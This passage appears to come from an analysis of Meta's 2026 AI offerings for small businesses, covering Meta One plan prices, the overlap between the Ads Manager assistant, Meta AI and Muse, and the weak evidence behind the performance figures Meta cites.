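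The lowest price is that of WhatsApp Plus, which adds mostly cosmetic features to one app. Meta lists six larger plans but gives no prices. The prices below for personal plans come from EMARKETER's *Meta AI’s paid tiers test whether ubiquity can translate into adoption*. Those for Essential and Advanced come from TechRepublic's *Meta Adds Paid Subscription Tiers Across Facebook, Instagram, and WhatsApp*, which reported them while Meta was still testing the plans.

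| Plan | For | Monthly price | Some of what it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Individuals | $7.99 | Extras in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, more AI images and videos |
| Premium | Individuals | $19.99 | Everything in Core, with a larger AI allowance |
| Essential | Businesses and creators | $14.99 | Verified badge, more automatic replies to customers |
| Advanced | Businesses and creators | $49.99 | Comparison with similar Instagram profiles, one chat a month with a human support agent |
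| Expert | Businesses and creators | Unclear | Account access for eight other people, five support chats a month |
| Max | Businesses and creators | Probably $499 | Account access for 30 other people, unlimited support chats, a strategy call every six months |

Meta doesn't give numbers for the AI allowances. Essential gives a business "more access" to automatic replies, Advanced gives "even more" and Max gives "maximum access". An owner can't tell how many more replies an upgrade from $14.99 to $49.99 buys.

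Meta explains on its AI usage help page that free users have a daily limit, while a subscriber's allowance lasts for a billing cycle. Unused allowance doesn't carry over to the next cycle. All the profiles in one Accounts Centre share the allowance, so an owner who makes dozens of videos for Instagram may have less left for analysing ads. A subscriber who runs out early may have to wait until the next cycle, and Meta doesn't explain whether the free daily limit still applies in the meantime.

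The main difficulty for Mac app users is choosing the right plan. According to the same help page, the personal plans include more use of Thinking mode, which suits a long audit of an ad account. But the page still uses an older name for the $7.99 plan, and Meta's newer list of plans mentions only images and videos. The business plans offer more images and videos for creators and more customer replies for businesses, but their descriptions don't mention Thinking mode. A shop that reaches its limit while analysing ads might therefore pay for Essential and still have the same limit.

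Premium looks like the better choice for that shop, but Meta doesn't sell it to Facebook Pages or Instagram business accounts. The owner can subscribe through a personal Facebook profile and put the shop's account in the same Accounts Centre, but that would link private and business activity, which a cautious owner might want to keep separate for privacy. Meta hasn't clarified which plan raises which limit, so for now it makes sense to use the free version until the owner reaches its limit.

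The Muse agent has its own paid plans, which Free Press Journal's *Meta Muse India Pricing Tipped* (2026) lists as Power and Max, so Meta now sells two different subscriptions called Max. It isn't clear whether a Meta One plan includes any extra use of Muse, and a firm that wants both may want to check before buying two plans.

### Meta's business products from April to October

The assistant inside Ads Manager is the oldest of these products. Meta introduced it to small businesses in 2025 and opened it to all advertisers and agencies in April 2026. It recommends changes to campaigns and helps with common account problems. It also appears in Meta Business Suite, where firms manage their pages and messages, and in Business Support Home, according to EMARKETER's *Meta expands AI business assistant to all advertisers*.

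In June, Meta made its Business Agent available worldwide through paid subscriptions. Unlike the other products, which are for a firm's owner or staff, the agent talks to customers. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta offers new AI messaging options for businesses* that it answers common questions on WhatsApp and Messenger and can collect customers' details. Meta announced a platform for building more advanced agents at the same event. A mistake by the Business Agent is more awkward than a bad chart, because the customer sees it before the business does. If the agent quotes last year's price for a wedding cake, the bakery has to honour that price or explain why it won't.

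The connectors and the Mac app followed in August. They bring a firm's posts, ads and Google files into one conversation, while the Ads Manager assistant focuses on advertising.

Meta then announced two products in two days. Meta Enterprise Platform, launched on 28 September, offers firms the Muse agents, the Muse API and the programming assistant Muse Code for their own operations. Meta hired Chirantan "CJ" Desai to run it as Chief Enterprise Platform Officer (Meta, 2026). The platform is for organisations of all sizes, but very small businesses are unlikely to need an API, so its customers will probably be firms with their own software developers.

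The next day, Meta launched Muse for Small Business, which *The Future Is for Everyone* (Meta, 2026) describes as an agent that works in the background towards a firm's goals. Its most useful feature may be its ability to connect to other services. *Meta launches Muse AI for SMBs* (Hutchinson, 2026) names QuickBooks, Shopify, Stripe, Slack, Canva, Figma, Zoom and GitHub, among others. Shops often record refunds and production costs in their accounting or sales software, so Muse could in principle find the figures there, whereas Meta AI needs a Google Sheet.

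In October, Meta gave the Ads Manager assistant a longer memory, added insights about the pictures and text in ads, and began testing a way for brands to upload their strategy and style guidelines, Hutchinson reports. Meta also planned to let the assistant carry out more tasks itself, which would make it more like Muse.

#### Which one to open

For most jobs, one of the products is a better fit than the others:

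| Task | Product |
|---|---|
| Fix a problem with an ad account, or improve a campaign while editing it | Ads Manager assistant |
| Answer customers' routine questions at night | Business Agent |
| Compare last month's posts, ads and order sheet | Meta AI with connectors, on any device |
| Get comments on a menu or advertisement that is open on the screen | Meta AI on the Mac |
| Draft a campaign, or do a job that involves several services | Muse for Small Business |
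| Add Meta's models to the firm's own software | Meta Enterprise Platform |

The products overlap most in analysing ads. An owner who wants to know why the ad cost per purchase rose in October can ask the Ads Manager assistant, Meta AI or Muse. The answers may differ, because each product may have different information about the firm. If the owner has told Meta AI that vases keep arriving broken, the Ads Manager assistant may still recommend spending more on vase ads. Meta hasn't made it clear whether the products share memory.

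The privacy terms also differ. Meta's promise to keep Muse conversations out of its ad systems doesn't cover Meta AI, and few owners will think about this when choosing between them.

One paid feature also overlaps with a free one. Meta AI will compare a firm with other brands for free, using public posts, and the Advanced plan includes a comparison with similar Instagram profiles. The paid version may use better data, but Meta's short description doesn't establish that, so an owner could try the free comparison first.

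### The figures Meta cites

In April, EMARKETER reported that the Ads Manager assistant had helped small businesses cut their cost per result by 12% and solve common problems at a 20% higher rate.

A 12% reduction would be worth having. It would lower the cost of a $25 purchase to $22, so a $600 budget would pay for about 27 purchases instead of 24. The 20% higher rate is harder to interpret, because it could mean that firms solve 60 problems out of 100 instead of 50, or 96 instead of 80.

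Neither figure comes with a stated comparison group. If Meta compared firms that used the assistant with firms that didn't, the users may have been more attentive advertisers who would have had lower costs anyway. If it compared the same firms before and after they used the assistant, costs may have fallen through normal variation. For example, a bakery whose cost per purchase varies between $20 and $30 is most likely to ask for help after a $30 month. If the next month is average, at $25, the cost falls by 17% even if the advice was useless.

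Meta may instead have given the assistant to a random selection of firms, which would make the 12% figure quite convincing. It could run such a test, since it offers similar ones to advertisers. But without a description of the method, the figure is weak evidence even for the Ads Manager assistant.

Most of the other figures are counts or totals, which don't show whether a product helped anyone:

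| Figure | Compared with | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 12% lower cost per result (April) | Not disclosed | Ads Manager assistant |
| 20% higher rate of solving problems (April) | Not disclosed | Ads Manager assistant |
| $60 billion a year from fully automated campaigns (2025) | Nothing | Meta's automated ad buying |
| Over 1 million businesses (June) | Nothing | Business Agent |
| 15 million subscriptions and trials (September) | Nothing | All of Meta One |
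| Over 10 million accounts (October) | Nothing | Muse agent in the US and Canada |
| 26% revenue growth (third quarter) | Same quarter of 2025 | All of Meta |

The $60 billion is an annual run rate, which Meta calculated by scaling up its revenue from a shorter period. It doesn't prove that advertisers prefer automation. EMARKETER notes that Meta now turns on its automated system, Advantage+, by default for several common goals, so some of these advertisers may never have chosen it.

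Mark Zuckerberg said on the October earnings call that more than 10 million people had set up a Muse account in about six weeks, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026). That is fast growth for a new product, but setting up an account takes much less commitment than running a business with Muse, and the total doesn't separate business users from personal ones. Alexandr Wang has said that plumbers, grocers and farmers already use Muse in their businesses, but he didn't give a number.

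None of these figures measures the Mac app. The April results came out four months before it existed, and the counts are for other products. Total revenue includes whatever the app contributed, but the app was available for only 43 of the quarter's 92 days, and any effect would be impossible to separate from that of everything else Meta did. Meta (2026) reported in July that revenue had grown even faster, by 28%, in the previous quarter. Neither the growth nor the slowdown can be attributed to the app.

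### What Meta has that its rivals lack

Zuckerberg argues that Meta is unusually well placed to sell AI to businesses. In his announcement of the enterprise platform, he lists Meta's models, agents, infrastructure and years of work with businesses as strengths "that few other companies have" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches enterprise AI platform to drive business opportunities*).

Meta's first three strengths don't distinguish it much from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which also have models and agents. The last one does, because millions of firms already use Meta's apps to advertise and talk to customers. Meta can put an assistant in front of a bakery owner while she is checking her ads, whereas OpenAI first has to persuade her to open ChatGPT and connect an account.

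This advantage is probably more important than exclusive data, since Claude and ChatGPT can already read Meta's ad accounts with the owner's permission.

Google is the clearest exception to Zuckerberg's claim. It also sells ads to small firms, and it runs the email and document services that many of them use. Meta AI can read those emails and documents only through Google's connections and under Google's rules. Meta therefore depends on a direct competitor to answer questions about these firms' office work.

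### Distrust, overlap and a late start

Meta has already put Meta AI in apps that most US internet users use, but most of them haven't tried it yet. In an EMARKETER survey, nine in ten had heard of the assistant, but only 28.3% had tried it. Firms that advertise on Instagram may be more interested than the general public surveyed, but adding a Mac app is unlikely to solve the problem by itself.

Distrust may be part of the reason. *Social media users hit back at Instagram's Adam Mosseri* (Combs, 2026) reports that users responded with hostility when Mosseri, the head of Instagram, promoted Meta One in September. Angry replies to an executive's post are poor evidence of what small businesses think, since satisfied customers rarely reply. The analyst Minda Smiley made a more serious point. She said the optimistic tone of Zuckerberg's essays on AI contrasts with growing anger over claims that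 social media harms children, which could make it harder for Meta to gain credibility in a field where it is "already a laggard".

In *Zuckerberg's vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*, Osmonbekov (2026) quotes Smiley and discusses the essay Zuckerberg published on 10 August. Zuckerberg's examples included an agent that monitors his sleep and plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter. Osmonbekov contrasts this domestic vision with the office work that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic emphasise. Nine days after the essay, Meta released a Mac app for advertisers and creators. The app makes spreadsheets, which readers of the essay would probably not have expected from Meta's next product.

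Meta was also late. Its rivals had Mac apps before August, and some of those apps could already operate the computer. In October, Zuckerberg called a newer model, Muse Wonder, "our first frontier model", which implies that the Muse Spark models available when the Mac app came out weren't at the frontier. Using a model behind the frontier matters less for summarizing last week's Instagram posts than for doing a difficult calculation across several files.

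The number of products is a weakness, which Meta could fix fairly easily by combining the three that analyse ads, or at least letting them share the information an owner has entered. For now, a small firm has to learn the difference between Meta AI, Muse and the Ads Manager assistant before it can get help with a $300 campaign.

The optimistic view is more convincing for advertising than for office work. A firm that runs Instagram ads has already given Meta the relevant data, so it risks little by asking Meta AI about those ads, and Meta can recover the assistant's cost if such firms buy slightly more ads. Distrust is a bigger obstacle when Meta asks for access to a company's email or a monthly fee, because the firm has more to lose and can choose good alternatives.

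Even if Meta succeeds with small advertisers, the revenue would cover only a small part of its AI spending. The $630 million from a 1% increase in advertising is less than 2% of what Meta spent on capital projects in the same quarter. Zuckerberg is counting on Muse to bring in more. He plans to make Muse use computing ten times more efficiently within a year and hopes for large profits within several years, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026), a Chinese report on the October earnings call.
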